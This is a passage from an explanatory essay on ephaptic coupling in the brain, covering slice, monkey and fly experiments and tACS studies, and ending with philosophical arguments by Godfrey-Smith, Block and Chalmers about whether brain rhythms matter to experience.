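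The best evidence against potassium as the cause comes from turning one half of the slice over, so that its upper layers lay beside the other half's lower layers. The voltage wave still crossed, but the frequency no longer changed. Turning the cells over should reverse a field's effect on the soma but make little difference to diffusing potassium. The group tested this in only three slices, though, and 6 of the 16 upright slices also showed no effect. At that rate, all three would show no effect about 5 per cent of the time even if turning one half over made no difference.

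The voltage also fell with distance roughly as a dipole's should. Across ten recording sites, the best fit was 1/r^2.1, very close to the inverse-square law, while the curve for diffusion fitted badly. But the averages over ten slices fell only to about half, from 6.70 microvolts at 1.5 mm to 3.54 microvolts at 3 mm, whereas an inverse-square law predicts a fall to a quarter.

### Microvolts across the cut

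Those averages are extremely small. The response at its origin averaged about 530 microvolts, and even the largest average that the group recorded across a cut was less than 19. The field along the pyramidal cells depends on the voltage difference between the upper and lower layers, where the electrodes were 0.75 mm apart. Suppose, generously, that one was at +6.7 microvolts while the other was at −6.7. The field along the cells would be

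13.4 µV / 0.75 mm ≈ 0.018 V/m

At a sensitivity of 0.2 mV per volt per metre, this field would shift the soma's voltage by less than 0.004 mV. A cortical cell's own voltage noise is at least 50 times larger, and the weakest constant field in the range that sped up activity in Fröhlich and McCormick's slices was almost 30 times stronger.

Cells near the cut were exposed to a stronger field. If the inverse-square law holds at short range, the voltage 0.3 mm from the active cells would be 25 times that at 1.5 mm, or nearly 170 microvolts. The same calculation gives a field of about 0.45 V/m, close to the bottom of the range in which applied fields have an effect. One plausible account is that the field slightly depolarised a narrow strip of cells along the cut, these cells began their Up states a little early, and ordinary synapses spread the activity through the rest of that half of the slice.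 Rebollo and colleagues recorded only outside the cells, so they could not measure the shift in membrane voltage directly.

Their computer model does support amplification by the network. It represents each half as a population of excitatory and inhibitory cells, uses the field strength from the recordings and lets the two populations interact only through that field. The Up states coincided more often than expected by chance, and one population's frequency followed the other's. When the modellers inverted the coupling, the frequency effect disappeared, as it had in the three slices. The model shows that a field could produce roughly this kind of effect, but it can't rule out other causes, because the group tuned its parameters to reproduce the slices' rhythm.

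### Cells packed for strong coupling

Even a few tightly packed neurons can produce large voltages when an electrical barrier surrounds them. The clearest example is in insects. A fruit fly's smell neurons sit in small groups inside fluid-filled hairs called sensilla, which insulate them from the rest of the body. A standing voltage across the wall of the hair helps drive current into the neurons. When one neuron responds to an odour, it reduces that voltage, which leaves less to drive current into its neighbour.

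*Olfactory receptor neurons are sensitive to stimulus onset asynchrony*, a 2024 paper, describes the standard test. An experimenter keeps neuron A active with an odour that only A detects, then adds a pulse of an odour that only B detects. When B responds, A fires less. In *Asymmetric ephaptic inhibition between compartmentalized olfactory receptor neurons*, Zhang, Tsang and colleagues (2019) confirmed that the link is electrical by joining two separate hairs with a tungsten electrode, which carries current but no chemical transmitter. They also found that the larger neuron usually inhibits the smaller one more than the reverse. The 2024 paper proposes that timing-dependent inhibition between the neurons could help a fly tell one odour source from two, because odours from a single source arrive together, while odours from separate sources tend to arrive at different times.

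Taste neurons in flies interact in a similar way, and there is evidence that this affects behaviour. In *An evolutionarily conserved cation channel tunes the sensitivity of gustatory neurons* (2025), neurons that detect sugar suppressed neighbours that detect bitter substances. The reverse effect was weak because the sugar neurons have HCN channels, which open when a membrane hyperpolarises and so counteract the inhibition. As a result, flies more readily eat sweet food laced with something bitter. A human version of the channel could replace the fly's own. Unlike inhibition between smell neurons, this inhibition did not depend on changes in the voltage across the hair. John Carlson, who led an earlier Yale study of smell neurons, says in The Scientist's *Neurons Talk Without Synapses* that there are "very few cases" in which ephaptic interactions have affected an animal's behaviour.

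Vertebrates have comparable arrangements. The Mauthner cells, a pair of giant neurons in the hindbrain of many fish, trigger the sudden turn that fish use to escape predators. A dense cap of fibres and supporting cells surrounds the start of each Mauthner cell's axon and gives the fluid there a high resistance. When inhibitory neurons fire into the cap, their current makes the fluid more positive by millivolts rather than microvolts. This inhibits the Mauthner cell before any transmitter can act. *Field effects in the CNS play functional roles*, by Weiss and Faber, surveys such effects, starting with this cell and extending to the mammalian cortex.

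In the cerebellum, the endings of basket cells wrap around the start of a Purkinje cell's axon and inhibit the cell electrically in much the same way. Purkinje cells can also excite one another. When one fires, it makes the fluid around the start of its axon more negative, which can prompt a close neighbour to fire within about a millisecond. This happens even though the cerebellum's large-scale field is normally tiny, so a weak LFP does not rule out strong coupling between adjacent cells.

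These cases leave little doubt that ephaptic coupling can serve a useful function in healthy animals. But most involve a few cells in fixed positions, and in several the coupling acts mainly in one direction. They resemble specialised connections more than a field that thousands of neurons generate and respond to together. Among these cases, only the coupling between neighbouring Purkinje cells comes close to such a field, and it acts only over short distances.

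### From slices to the intact brain

Experiments on brain slices allow manipulations that are difficult or impossible in a living animal, such as turning half of a network upside down. They can show that a field of natural strength shifts spikes and that activity can cross a gap with no synapses. However, they could overestimate or underestimate the size of these effects in an intact brain.

A slice has fewer neurons than the tissue it came from, and each group of cells has neighbours on only two sides. Rebollo and colleagues compared a row of model columns with a sheet in which each column had six neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, synchrony between an unstimulated central column and the rest was 0.24 in the row and 0.38 in the sheet. By this estimate, slices understate the effect. But a thin slice with air above it confines currents that would spread in three dimensions in a whole brain,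 and this tends to make the voltages larger. A slice has also lost most of its input from elsewhere. In a living brain, that input can mask the effect of a weak field or set the cells' timing.

Most of the network experiments also used the slow oscillation or something close to it, which is the most favourable case for a weak field. Rebollo and colleagues estimate that ephaptic coupling would change the firing rate by only about 1 per cent in cells firing irregularly, as they do during waking, but they still expect a notable effect during deep sleep. Testing either prediction requires a living brain. As a step towards this, Subramanian, Chiang and colleagues (2022) repeated the cut-hippocampus experiment in live rats, as reported in *Theta waves, neural spikes and seizures can propagate by ephaptic coupling*.

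## Evidence from intact brains and the dispute over its meaning

Experimenters can block the synapses in a slice, but doing so in a living brain would stop most of what it does, so they need other ways to separate the field's effects from those of synaptic currents. Suppose a monkey remembers a location better on trials when a brain rhythm is strong. The rhythm's field may have helped, or a third factor such as alertness may have separately strengthened the rhythm and improved the monkey's memory.

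Jalaldoust and Zabeh (2025), in *A Causal Formulation of Spike-Wave Duality*, express the problem in the notation of causal inference. P(B) is the probability of a behaviour B in ordinary recordings, and P(B; do(W)) is its probability when an experimenter imposes a brain wave W. If the two differ, the wave influences the behaviour. Even extensive recordings cannot establish this without assumptions about what causes what. Some studies of intact brains rely on such assumptions, and in others, experimenters apply a field from outside.

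### Fields calculated from a memory task

The boldest claims come from Dimitris Pinotsis of City St George's, University of London, and Earl Miller of MIT. In 2023 they reanalysed recordings from two macaques that had learned to remember one of six positions on a screen. A target appeared and vanished, and the monkey had to remember its position for 750 milliseconds before looking there for a sip of water. Grids of 32 electrodes recorded LFPs in two areas of cortex that help control eye movements, the frontal eye field and the supplementary eye field. ("Field" in these names just means an area.)

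Pinotsis and Miller estimated both the neurons' activity and the electric field from these LFPs. They first trained a model to infer how the average membrane voltage varied across each patch of cortex. They then treated each patch as a bundle of parallel fibres and calculated the field it would produce in the surrounding fluid. Finally, they added a term that let this field alter the membrane voltage, and compared how well the model fitted new data with and without the term.

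The version with ephaptic coupling fitted better for four of the six remembered positions in the frontal eye field and two of the six in the supplementary eye field. For most of the others, the model predicted implausibly large effects, in one case a change of about 600 per cent. Pinotsis and Miller blame the model, which is valid only for small fluctuations. But one would also expect a poor fit if there were no coupling, so their case depends heavily on a second test.

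That test was Granger causality, which measures whether one quantity helps to predict another better than the other's past values alone. It normally uses the past to predict the future. Because a field acts almost instantly, Pinotsis and Miller used space instead of time, and tested whether knowing the field at one moment helped to predict activity at a neighbouring spot. For one remembered position, the score in the frontal eye field was 7.83 from field to activity and 0.04 from activity to field. The other positions and the second area gave similar results.

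They also found that the calculated field in one of the two areas helped predict the field in the other during brief windows, and they concluded that fields help transfer memories between areas. MIT News' *Brain networks encoding memory come together via electric fields* reports their analogy: the neurons are musicians, the brain areas are sections of the orchestra, and the field is the conductor.

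### Prediction and physical influence

The Granger scores are problematic as measures of physical influence. The neurons' currents generate the whole field, so a true measure of causation would be high from neurons to field, but the scores in that direction are close to zero.

The scores could be lopsided even if no neuron responded to the field. The calculated field at each point blends the activity of the surrounding patch, so it helps to predict activity at neighbouring spots. Blending also makes the field smooth, so its own nearby values predict it well and the activity adds little. Pinotsis and Miller compare their method to using gravity measurements to find minerals underground, but those measurements help to predict where the minerals are even though gravity did not put them there.

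Pinotsis and Miller's theoretical argument has a similar weakness. It uses synergetics, a theory of self-organising systems in which slow variables control fast ones, much as temperature controls whether water freezes. They treat the field as the slow variable, partly because physicists call it quasi-static and partly because their calculated fields varied less than the neurons' activity did. However, a quasi-static field follows its currents without delay, so it changes as fast as they do. The field also averages over many neurons, and such an average varies less than the activity of individual neurons whether or not it controls them.

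The evidence that the two areas shared a memory through their fields is puzzling too. Pinotsis and Miller measured how differently each area represented the six positions, then compared the two areas' patterns on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. The mismatch was about 0.5 for the calculated fields, 0.3 for neural activity and 0.2 for the LFPs. Only the result for the fields was statistically significant, even though the fields matched least well.

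These objections don't show that the conclusion is false, but Pinotsis and Miller inferred the field's influence from a model and did not test it by changing the field.

### Fluctuations from trial to trial

The same limitation applies to *Ephaptic coupling can explain variability in neural activity* (Pinotsis and Miller, 2026), which uses LFPs from the prefrontal cortex during the same kind of task. The power of brain rhythms varies between trials even when the animal does the same thing each time. Neuroscientists usually attribute this to changes in the cells' excitability or to chemicals that regulate it. Pinotsis and Miller again found that the field influenced the neurons more strongly than the neurons influenced the field, and that the field's influence rose and fell with the power of the rhythms. They suggest that neurons and fields continuously shape each other.

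MIT News' *Electric fields help guide neural activity, even from moment to moment* quotes Pinotsis and Miller's summary: "The larger the variability, the more evident the top-down organizing effects." Ephaptic coupling predicts this, since a stronger rhythm produces a stronger field. However, the estimates of the coupling and the power of the rhythms both come from the local field potential (LFP), so anything that changes the LFP could change both. Pinotsis and Miller also hope for medical uses, because a doctor might be able to adjust a field but could not adjust every faulty synapse.

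Both studies are connected to a broader hypothesis called cytoelectric coupling. According to this hypothesis, fields also alter the cytoskeleton, the protein scaffolding inside neurons, in ways that prepare the cells to oscillate together. The monkey experiments recorded electrical signals, so they could not show whether the cytoskeleton changed.

### Weak currents through the scalp

Other researchers do change the field. In transcranial alternating current stimulation (tACS), scalp electrodes pass a current of about one or two milliamperes (mA) through the head. This adds to the brain's own field instead of removing it, but it tests whether weak fields can affect neurons in an awake brain.

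Krause, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Transcranial alternating current stimulation entrains single-neuron activity in the primate brain*, recorded 197 neurons deep in the brains of two macaques. The measured fields peaked at 0.28 V/m in one animal and 0.35 V/m in the other. At a sensitivity of 0.2 mV per V/m, these fields shift the voltage at the soma by no more than 0.07 mV. Yet 86 of the neurons, or 44 per cent, significantly changed how closely their spikes followed the cycle of the alternating current, and 77 of those followed it more closely. Firing rates changed in only 7 per cent of cells, about as many as expected by chance.

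The group expressed this as a phase-locking value, which runs from 0 to 1 like the measure of bunching in the slice experiments. One neuron's value rose from 0.003 to 0.73, but this was exceptional. Hippocampal cells stimulated at 20 cycles per second were the most responsive, and their median during stimulation was only 0.11. Two neurons 150 micrometres apart could respond quite differently.

Other monkey experiments had broadly similar results. In *Induced neural phase precession through exogenous electric fields*, fields of roughly 0.1 to 0.75 V/m entrained 57 to 59 per cent of 81 neurons without changing their firing rates. Preliminary results in *TACS effects on single-neuron and network activity* show the phase-locking value rising from 0.03 to 0.24 as the current increased from 0.2 to 0.8 mA. *Neuronal effects of epicranial current stimulation in macaque cortex* found that locking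 increased with field strength when the current was spread widely, but not when it was focused and the fields were weaker.

These responses are surprisingly strong for such weak fields. In the rat slices that Anastassiou's group studied, a 30 Hz field had no detectable effect below about 5.6 V/m, but the monkeys' neurons responded at 20 and 40 Hz to fields about a twentieth as strong. The slices had no working synapses, so one explanation is that an active network amplifies weak fields. Another is that the current affected the neurons by some route other than the field in the brain.

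### Nerves in the skin

The most likely alternative route is through the skin. *tACS motor system effects can be caused by transcutaneous stimulation* (Asamoah, Khatoun and Mc Laughlin, 2019) reports that fields in the skin are 20 to 100 times stronger than those in the cortex. A current of 1 mA can produce 20 V/m in the skin, where nerves respond at 4 to 6 V/m. These nerves could then send a rhythmic signal to the brain through ordinary synapses.

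Asamoah and colleagues tested this in anaesthetised rats. Current applied to a limb made neurons in the motor cortex fire in time with it, although little if any of the current reached the brain. In people, numbing the scalp weakened the effect of tACS on tremor, and stimulating an arm instead of the head still affected the tremor. But the rat experiments also support a direct effect. When the group removed the scalp and applied current to the skull, neurons locked to the rhythm even in the weakest field range tested, up to about 0.9 V/m.

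In *tACS entrains neural activity while somatosensory input is blocked*, Vieira, Krause and Pack (2020) applied an anaesthetic cream to monkeys' scalps. In the hippocampus, tACS entrained 50 per cent of neurons without the cream and 45 per cent with it. In V4, a visual area on the surface of the brain, the figures were 46 and 33 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the V4 figure with the cream comes from only 15 neurons.

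The spikes' timing also points to a direct effect. They clustered around the peak of the current, whereas a signal from the skin would arrive late. At 20 cycles per second, a delay of 6.25 milliseconds would shift the spikes by an eighth of a cycle. In the earlier experiments, moving the electrodes three or four centimetres to the other side of the head removed the effect, even though the skin received similar stimulation. The cream may not reach the larger nerves deeper in the head, so Vieira and colleagues do not rule out a contribution from them. Fields of a few tenths of a volt per metre probably act directly on neurons in these areas, but nerves in the skin may explain much of the effect on movement.

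### Competition with the brain's own rhythms

An external field can also weaken a rhythm. In *Brain stimulation competes with ongoing oscillations for control of spike timing*, Krause, Vieira and colleagues (2022) studied neurons in V4, many of which already fire in time with a natural rhythm of about five cycles per second. A field of about 1 V/m at that frequency reduced locking in 30 per cent of 157 neurons and increased it in only 11 per cent. At 20 cycles per second, where the natural rhythm was weak, tACS increased locking in 22 per cent of neurons.

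Doubling the current often restored the locking, but at a different point in the cycle. In one neuron, the phase-locking value fell from 0.159 to about zero at 1 mA, then returned to 0.158 at 2 mA. The weaker field had disrupted the neuron's locking to the natural rhythm, and the stronger field then locked its firing to the applied rhythm.

This competition may help explain disappointing results in people. In 2017 researchers applied tACS at about one cycle per second to 13 patients who had electrodes in their brains before epilepsy surgery. Yeager reports in *Study Raises Questions About Brain Stimulation Boosting Memory* that it had no effect on brain waves linked to memory. In slices, slow rhythms like this are the most sensitive to weak fields, but a sleeping person's own slow waves may be too strong for the applied current to compete with.

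The dose is also uncertain. Krause and colleagues cite an estimate that 75 per cent of the current never enters the skull. In epilepsy patients, the field measured in the cortex was below 1 V/m. The field also varies between individuals. Liu and colleagues describe two anaesthetised monkeys in which similar currents produced median fields of 0.21 and 0.39 V/m. The difference probably arose because the first animal's larger head muscles diverted more of the current.

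Evidence from single neurons in living people is scarce, because electrodes in patients' brains usually cannot distinguish one cell from another. *Traveling-wave transcranial alternating current stimulation (twtACS)* (2026) reports that waves imposed through the scalp improved people's performance on cognitive tasks, depending on which way the waves travelled. But *Intensity-dependent tACS entrainment effects in a cortical microcircuit*, a modelling paper from the same year, calls tACS's ability to entrain neurons robustly "controversial".

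### The strength of human fields

The monkey experiments matter for ephaptic coupling only if the brain's own fields are about as strong as those tACS produces. Ruffini and colleagues estimated that they are. For their main computer model, they reconstructed the head's tissues from a brain scan and placed 133 dipoles on 5.3 square centimetres of cortex.

A simpler calculation gives a similar answer. If dipoles cover a wide sheet of cortex with thickness h, most of the current returns through the sheet itself, and the field inside it is roughly

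E = p / (σh)

where p is the dipole strength per unit area and σ is the conductivity. Ruffini and colleagues cite measurements of p in human cortex of 0.16 to 0.77 nanoampere-metres per square millimetre. With σ at 0.4 siemens per metre and h at 2.5 mm, the field is about 0.16 to 0.77 V/m. It would shift the voltage at the soma by roughly 0.02 to 0.15 mV.

If an applied field of 0.3 V/m can alter spike timing, a natural field of that strength should be able to as well. But a natural field occurs alongside the synaptic input that produced it, and neurons already following a strong synaptic rhythm may respond only slightly to the field.

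Ruffini and colleagues also calculated an index of ephaptic coupling for 401 healthy people aged 16 to 83. The index combines the distances between patches of cortex with their relative orientations. It fell with age, and one likely reason is that the brain's folds widen. Typical widths range from about 1 mm in younger adults to 3 mm in older ones, and at three times the distance a single dipole's field is a twenty-seventh as strong. The index depends only on anatomy, so its decline does not show that neurons in older people influence one another less.

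### What the coupling might be good for

Pinotsis and Miller suggest that fields keep a memory stable while the activity of individual neurons varies. Another proposal concerns the population code, the information that many neurons carry jointly. Situational Intelligence's *Ephaptic coupling improves the neural population code* (2026) summarises work published in July that starts from the field each spike creates. It contrasts this with the usual approach, in which an experimenter imposes the field from outside.

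Whether coupling improves a code depends on how it changes the neurons' shared noise. Suppose the brain averages the responses of N neurons, each with noise variance s², and any two neurons' noise has a correlation of c. The variance of the average is

s² [1/N + c(1 − 1/N)]

For 1,000 neurons with independent noise, the variance is 0.001 s². If coupling raises the correlation to 0.01, the variance becomes about eleven times larger. Coupling can therefore make this kind of code less precise if it makes neighbours fluctuate together, or more precise if it makes them fluctuate in opposite directions. Synchrony could still help if the receiving neurons respond to the timing of spikes instead of their average number.

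Other proposed benefits are also conditional. In *Regular afferent activity and structural homogeneity gate ephaptic synchronization*, a 2026 model of touch signals in the spinal cord, ephaptic coupling partly synchronised the signals, but only when some fibres fired regularly and the fibres had similar diameters. Hunt and MacIver cite a computational study in which ephaptic coupling made the activity of brain networks 7 to 13 per cent more complex, though greater complexity is not necessarily useful. They also describe experiments on rodent and human cortex in which pyramidal cells followed both slow and fast fields, while two classes of inhibitory cell followed mainly fast ones. A field could therefore affect some kinds of cell more than others, depending on its frequency.

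### The by-product view

Many neuroscientists doubt that the brain uses its fields. Jalaldoust and Zabeh describe the predominant view that neurons compute with spikes, and they give reasons to think that waves are epiphenomenal, meaning that they reflect the causes of behaviour without influencing it. The waves that electrodes record are the summed activity of many cells, so they may be too coarse to guide individual neurons. The most persistent rhythms also occur in sleep and unconsciousness, when they cannot be controlling active behaviour.

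Neither argument is decisive, because even a coarse field could shift the timing of many cells at once, and strong rhythms in sleep do not rule out a role for weaker ones in waking. On the other side, Jalaldoust and Zabeh note that doctors use brain waves to monitor patients under anaesthesia. This shows that the waves are informative but does not show that they cause anything.

Evidence that a rhythm matters is also not evidence that its field matters, because neurons that fire together deliver their signals to other cells at the same moment, which can have a large effect through synapses alone. The view that the field is only a by-product is hard to defend, since fields do shift membrane voltages. A more plausible version accepts those shifts but holds that they are too small to change what an animal does.

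### Cancelling the field in a behaving animal

To decide between these views, an experimenter would have to cancel the natural field while an animal performed a task. Electrodes at several depths would measure the field along the pyramidal cells, and a controller would inject an opposing current within a few milliseconds. Cancelling a field E requires a current density of σE, where σ is the conductivity of the tissue. For a field of 1 V/m, this is about 0.4 microamperes per square millimetre of cortex.

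Durand's laboratory held the field at zero at one spot in a slice, but doing so across a region of a living brain would be much harder. The field's strength and direction change along the folds of the cortex, so a few electrodes could cancel it in one place and strengthen it in another. The competition experiments in V4 came closer to this test than most, but their current followed a fixed rhythm and was not designed to mirror the natural field.

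The experiment would also need a control for side effects, such as stimulation of nearby nerves. Reversing the current's polarity would provide one, because the reversed current would have similar side effects but would double the field instead of cancelling it. In the monkeys' memory task, Pinotsis and Miller's account predicts that cancelling the field would disrupt coordination between the two areas and cause more errors, while doubling it would have a different effect. If the field is a by-product, both currents should affect the animal equally or not at all.

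A negative result would be weak evidence without many trials. If cancelling the field reduced the monkeys' accuracy from 90 to 89 per cent, an experimenter would need about 15,000 trials in each condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Spike timing would be a better first measure, since weak fields change it even when they don't change the firing rate.

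## The view that large-scale patterns of brain activity matter to experience

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith holds a version of the view that large-scale patterns of brain activity, such as rhythms, matter to experience. This view is compatible with strong ephaptic coupling and also with none. Suppose an experimenter cancelled the field in a monkey's brain and the monkey did its memory task as well as before. The field would look like a by-product, but the brain's rhythms might still matter to what the monkey experiences, because synapses could sustain them without the field.

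### Networks and rhythms

In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) distinguishes cell-to-cell signalling through synapses from large-scale dynamic patterns of nervous system activity, such as the rhythms in an EEG, which can span much of a brain. These patterns come mostly from ions crossing membranes in amounts too small to set off a spike. Godfrey-Smith conjectures that felt experience depends on the combination of the two kinds of activity.

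Godfrey-Smith calls this view the neural dynamics of subjectivity. Subjectivity here means having a point of view, which animals have because they sense, act and link the two. In *Inferring Consciousness in Phylogenetically Distant Organisms* (2024), he describes experience as characteristic of nervous systems that realise subjectivity through both network interactions and large-scale patterns of activity. A slice of cortex in a dish produces rhythms but neither senses nor acts, so it would not fit this description.

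The view differs from field theories of consciousness, such as those of Johnjoe McFadden and Susan Pockett. If an experimenter cancelled the field but synapses kept every rhythm going, those theories would imply that experience had changed or disappeared, while Godfrey-Smith's view would not. The neuroscientist Walter Freeman made a similar distinction in *Indirect biological measures of consciousness from field studies of brains as dynamical systems* (2007). He suggested that patterns of activity spread across each hemisphere may represent the contents of consciousness, but he called the electric and magnetic potentials that accompany these patterns epiphenomenal. In recordings from rabbits and people, the oscillations spread across the cortex, sometimes outwards from a point and sometimes inwards towards one, at a rate that Freeman attributed to the speed of signals along axons.

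Ephaptic coupling could still help Godfrey-Smith's case. In *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, Godfrey-Smith (2026) denies that brain rhythms are just cell-to-cell signalling described at a larger scale, because rhythms and spikes affect each other. If cells interacted only through synapses, a critic could reply that a rhythm only summarizes the network's activity. Ephaptic coupling is one way the summed activity of many cells can act on each of them.

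Godfrey-Smith argues that the brain's rhythmic activity is well suited to explain why experience has so many aspects. At any moment a person may be attending to one thing while background sounds, posture, mood and tiredness also affect how things feel. He calls the total an experiential profile. A brain is full of spontaneous rhythms, and many influences can alter them at once, so its state reflects sights, sounds and the condition of the body together.

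Godfrey-Smith describes this part of the argument as speculative. Many influences also combine to shape a weather system, and few people think a storm has experiences. The resemblance could help explain what experience is like in a creature that has it, but it's weaker evidence about which things have it. He still thinks the resemblance gives his view an advantage over the philosopher Ned Block's proposal that the constant switching between electrical and chemical signals in nervous systems may matter to consciousness. The switching makes sense as a design, because chemical synapses make it easier for a brain to rewire itself through experience and electrical signals are fast, but Godfrey-Smith doesn't see why it would explain feeling.

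### Gamma rhythms and the binding problem

The most famous proposed link between rhythms and consciousness concerns vision. Some neurons respond to colour and others to shape. When someone sees a red square beside a green circle, the neurons for both colours and both shapes are active, and the brain needs some way to register that the red belongs with the square. Neuroscientists call this the binding problem.

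In the late twentieth century, Wolf Singer, Francis Crick, Christof Koch and others proposed that neurons responding to the same object fire in step, at a gamma rhythm. If someone sees a red square and a green circle, and the rhythm is 40 cycles per second, the neurons for "red" and "square" might fire together at the start of each 25-millisecond cycle, and those for "green" and "circle" about 12 milliseconds later. Studies of cats and people found synchrony between the two hemispheres that seemed to group neurons in this way. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth counts Crick and Koch's 1990 paper among the classic works linking such synchrony to conscious perception.

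As of 2026, Godfrey-Smith calls this link "very controversial". It combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false. Neurons that respond to the same object might synchronise without the brain using that synchrony. If the brain does use synchrony to group features, it might do so unconsciously as well as consciously.

The extracellular field is also unlikely to keep gamma rhythms synchronized, because gamma fields barely shift a cell's voltage and synapses can produce the rhythm by themselves. So even if the hypothesis is correct, it gives little support to theories that identify experience with the field.

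Godfrey-Smith takes from the gamma hypothesis the more general idea that rhythms, not necessarily gamma, could organise signalling between cells, for instance by allowing neurons in distant areas to fire at the same time. Some neuroscientists go further and suggest that the rhythms themselves represent things.

### Sleep, anaesthesia and the by-product objection

Brain rhythms change when a person falls asleep or goes under anaesthetic, and they differ between relaxed and attentive waking. If these rhythms matter to experience, their kind must matter and not just their strength. The slow oscillation of deep sleep is highly synchronised, yet people woken from deep sleep often report no experience.

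These changes could also be side effects. Physical oscillators, such as pendulum clocks, tend to synchronize with one another, and neurons may oscillate just because of how cells work. The rhythms would then speed up or slow down with whatever the brain was doing. Godfrey-Smith also considers the possibility that rhythms keep the brain's activity under control without contributing to thought or feeling.

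A 2025 study of fruit flies fits this second possibility. HealthCapital's *Charité study in Nature uncovers fundamental processes in the fly brain* reports that slow waves in a sleeping fly's brain create periods when an intense stimulus could wake it. The waves would then have a real function, but as a filter that helps the fly stay asleep.

Rhythms are widespread among animals, which a sceptic could also use against the view, since oscillating may just be something that nervous systems do. Rhythms occur in bees, flies and octopuses, and in a simple form even in Hydra, a relative of jellyfish with at most a few thousand neurons. Godfrey-Smith replies that the links between rhythms and sleep, anaesthesia and attention are widespread too. Leung, Mahmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Wakefulness can be distinguished from general anesthesia and sleep in flies*, applied a huge set of statistical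 measures to brain recordings and could tell waking flies from sleeping and anaesthetised ones. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it less likely that they found the pattern merely by trying so many measures. However, a signal can indicate an animal's state without producing it.

Godfrey-Smith expects experience to come in degrees, with no sharp line between animals that have it and animals that don't. Hydra's simple rhythms are therefore less of a problem for the view, but the view is also harder to test, because no animal with rhythms would be a clear counterexample.

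### Attention in fruit flies

The experiments that most influenced Godfrey-Smith come from Bruno van Swinderen's laboratory at the University of Queensland, which studies attention in fruit flies. In 2003 van Swinderen and Ralph Greenspan moved an object through a fly's field of view while recording from its brain. They saw a slow wave and a faster beta rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles per second. The beta response changed when they linked the object to a reward, and it depended on the object's shape but not on its brightness contrast with the background. The slow wave showed the opposite pattern. In a sleep-like state, the beta response became much weaker but the slow wave did not. Beta therefore seemed to reflect the fly's interest in the object more than the light reaching its eyes.

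Grabowska, Jeans and colleagues (2020) took this further with an experiment reported in *Oscillations in the central brain of Drosophila are phase locked to attended visual features*.

1. They tethered a fly inside a wraparound screen and tracked which objects it tried to walk towards. As the Queensland Brain Institute's *Fruit fly offers new insights into attention and sleep* (2020) explains, flies approached large objects and avoided small ones.
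2. They made a large and a small object flicker at different rates, both slower than beta. Each flicker produced a matching signal in the brain, which served as a tag for that object.
3. They recorded local field potentials in the central complex, a part of the fly's brain involved in navigation and decisions. Normally, the recordings matched the large object's flicker more closely.
4. They used light to switch on a reward circuit in the fly's brain, so that the fly came to associate the small object with reward.
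5. They showed both objects again. The fly was now more likely to attend to the small one, and its beta rhythm locked to that object's flicker.

The last step is impressive because the same two objects were in view, so the difference in beta followed the fly's attention and not simply what was on the screen. But the group manipulated the reward circuit, not the beta rhythm itself. The circuit could have redirected attention through some other mechanism, with the change in beta as a consequence. To show that beta contributes to attention, an experimenter would have to disrupt beta while leaving the reward circuit alone, then check whether the fly still chose the small object.

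Attention is also not the same as experience. *Awareness and consciousness in humans and animals*, a review of evidence across species, warns that the fly's beta activity might reflect an automatic sorting of objects into good and bad. Some of the fly's behaviour is more flexible than a fixed sorting would allow, though a flexible response could still be unconscious. Flies usually prefer a vertical green bar to a green square, but van de Poll and van Swinderen's *Balancing Prediction and Surprise* (2021) describes how they briefly turn to the square if it is new to them, and how novelty sets off beta oscillations.

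Most of the evidence for Godfrey-Smith's view is therefore correlational, as he acknowledges. The main exception he cites is a human study in which stimulation through the scalp made a slow brain rhythm more synchronised and people did better at memory tasks. This evidence is stronger because the experimenters changed the rhythm. But some effects of such stimulation may come from nerves in the skin, and better memory doesn't show that the rhythm contributed to anyone's experience.

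### Block's question about flickering lights

Block asked Godfrey-Smith why flickering lights don't disturb experience if rhythms matter so much. Electric lights and similar devices expose the brain to flicker at many frequencies, which might be expected to interfere with its rhythms, yet people notice little or nothing. Godfrey-Smith reports the objection and answers only that it is a good question.

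Frequency may be part of the answer. Many lights on mains electricity flicker 100 or 120 times a second, faster than the beta and gamma rhythms, and neurons follow such fast flicker poorly. This does not address slower flicker, which neurons do follow. Grabowska's tags depended on that response, and researchers use the same technique to track attention in people.

The brain also doesn't follow every flicker equally. *Competing visual flicker reveals attention-like rivalry in the fly brain* found that a fly's electrical response to a flickering object depended on what the fly was doing, what it had seen before and how much the object stood out. A flicker in the background may therefore have little effect on the rhythms that matter. Strong natural rhythms can also resist an outside one, as they did in monkeys' visual cortex when applied currents competed with them for control of neurons.

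These replies explain why ordinary flicker might do little. They also suggest that flicker strong enough to take over a natural rhythm should alter experience. Bright stroboscopic light does make many people see colours and patterns that are not there, but this is weak support for the view, since any strong and unusual input to the visual system might have a similar effect.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

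Functionalists have a well-known argument that the material of a brain makes no difference to experience. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) imagines replacing a person's neurons with silicon chips, one at a time. Each chip does the same job as the neuron it replaces, so the brain's organisation and the person's behaviour stay the same. If the all-silicon brain had no experience, then experience must have either vanished with the replacement of a single neuron or faded gradually. If it faded, a rational, attentive person would at some stage go on describing vivid colours while hardly experiencing any. Chalmers finds this very implausible and concludes that the silicon brain would have the same experiences as the original.

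Block objects that the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. If experience depends on the material, it would change during the replacement, whatever the person said. Seth adds that the person might not notice, because experience can change without the person experiencing it as a change.

Godfrey-Smith disputes an earlier step, the assumption that a chip could do exactly what a neuron does. He argues that functional sameness comes in degrees. For example, a process in the copy might take a millisecond longer, or two processes might be slightly less synchronised. There is no correct answer to how closely the timing must match for the copy to count as a perfect duplicate. As the replacements continue, small differences build up inside the brain and in the person's behaviour, so there is no reason to assume that experience stays the same.

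Small delays could add up and disrupt a rhythm. At 40 cycles per second, a one-millisecond delay is 4 per cent of a cycle. If ten chips in a chain each added that delay, the last would fire 10 milliseconds late, or 40 per cent of a cycle, and could stop firing in time with cells that used to fire at the same moment. Better chips would reduce the delay, but they would also have to reproduce all of a neuron's other effects on its neighbours.

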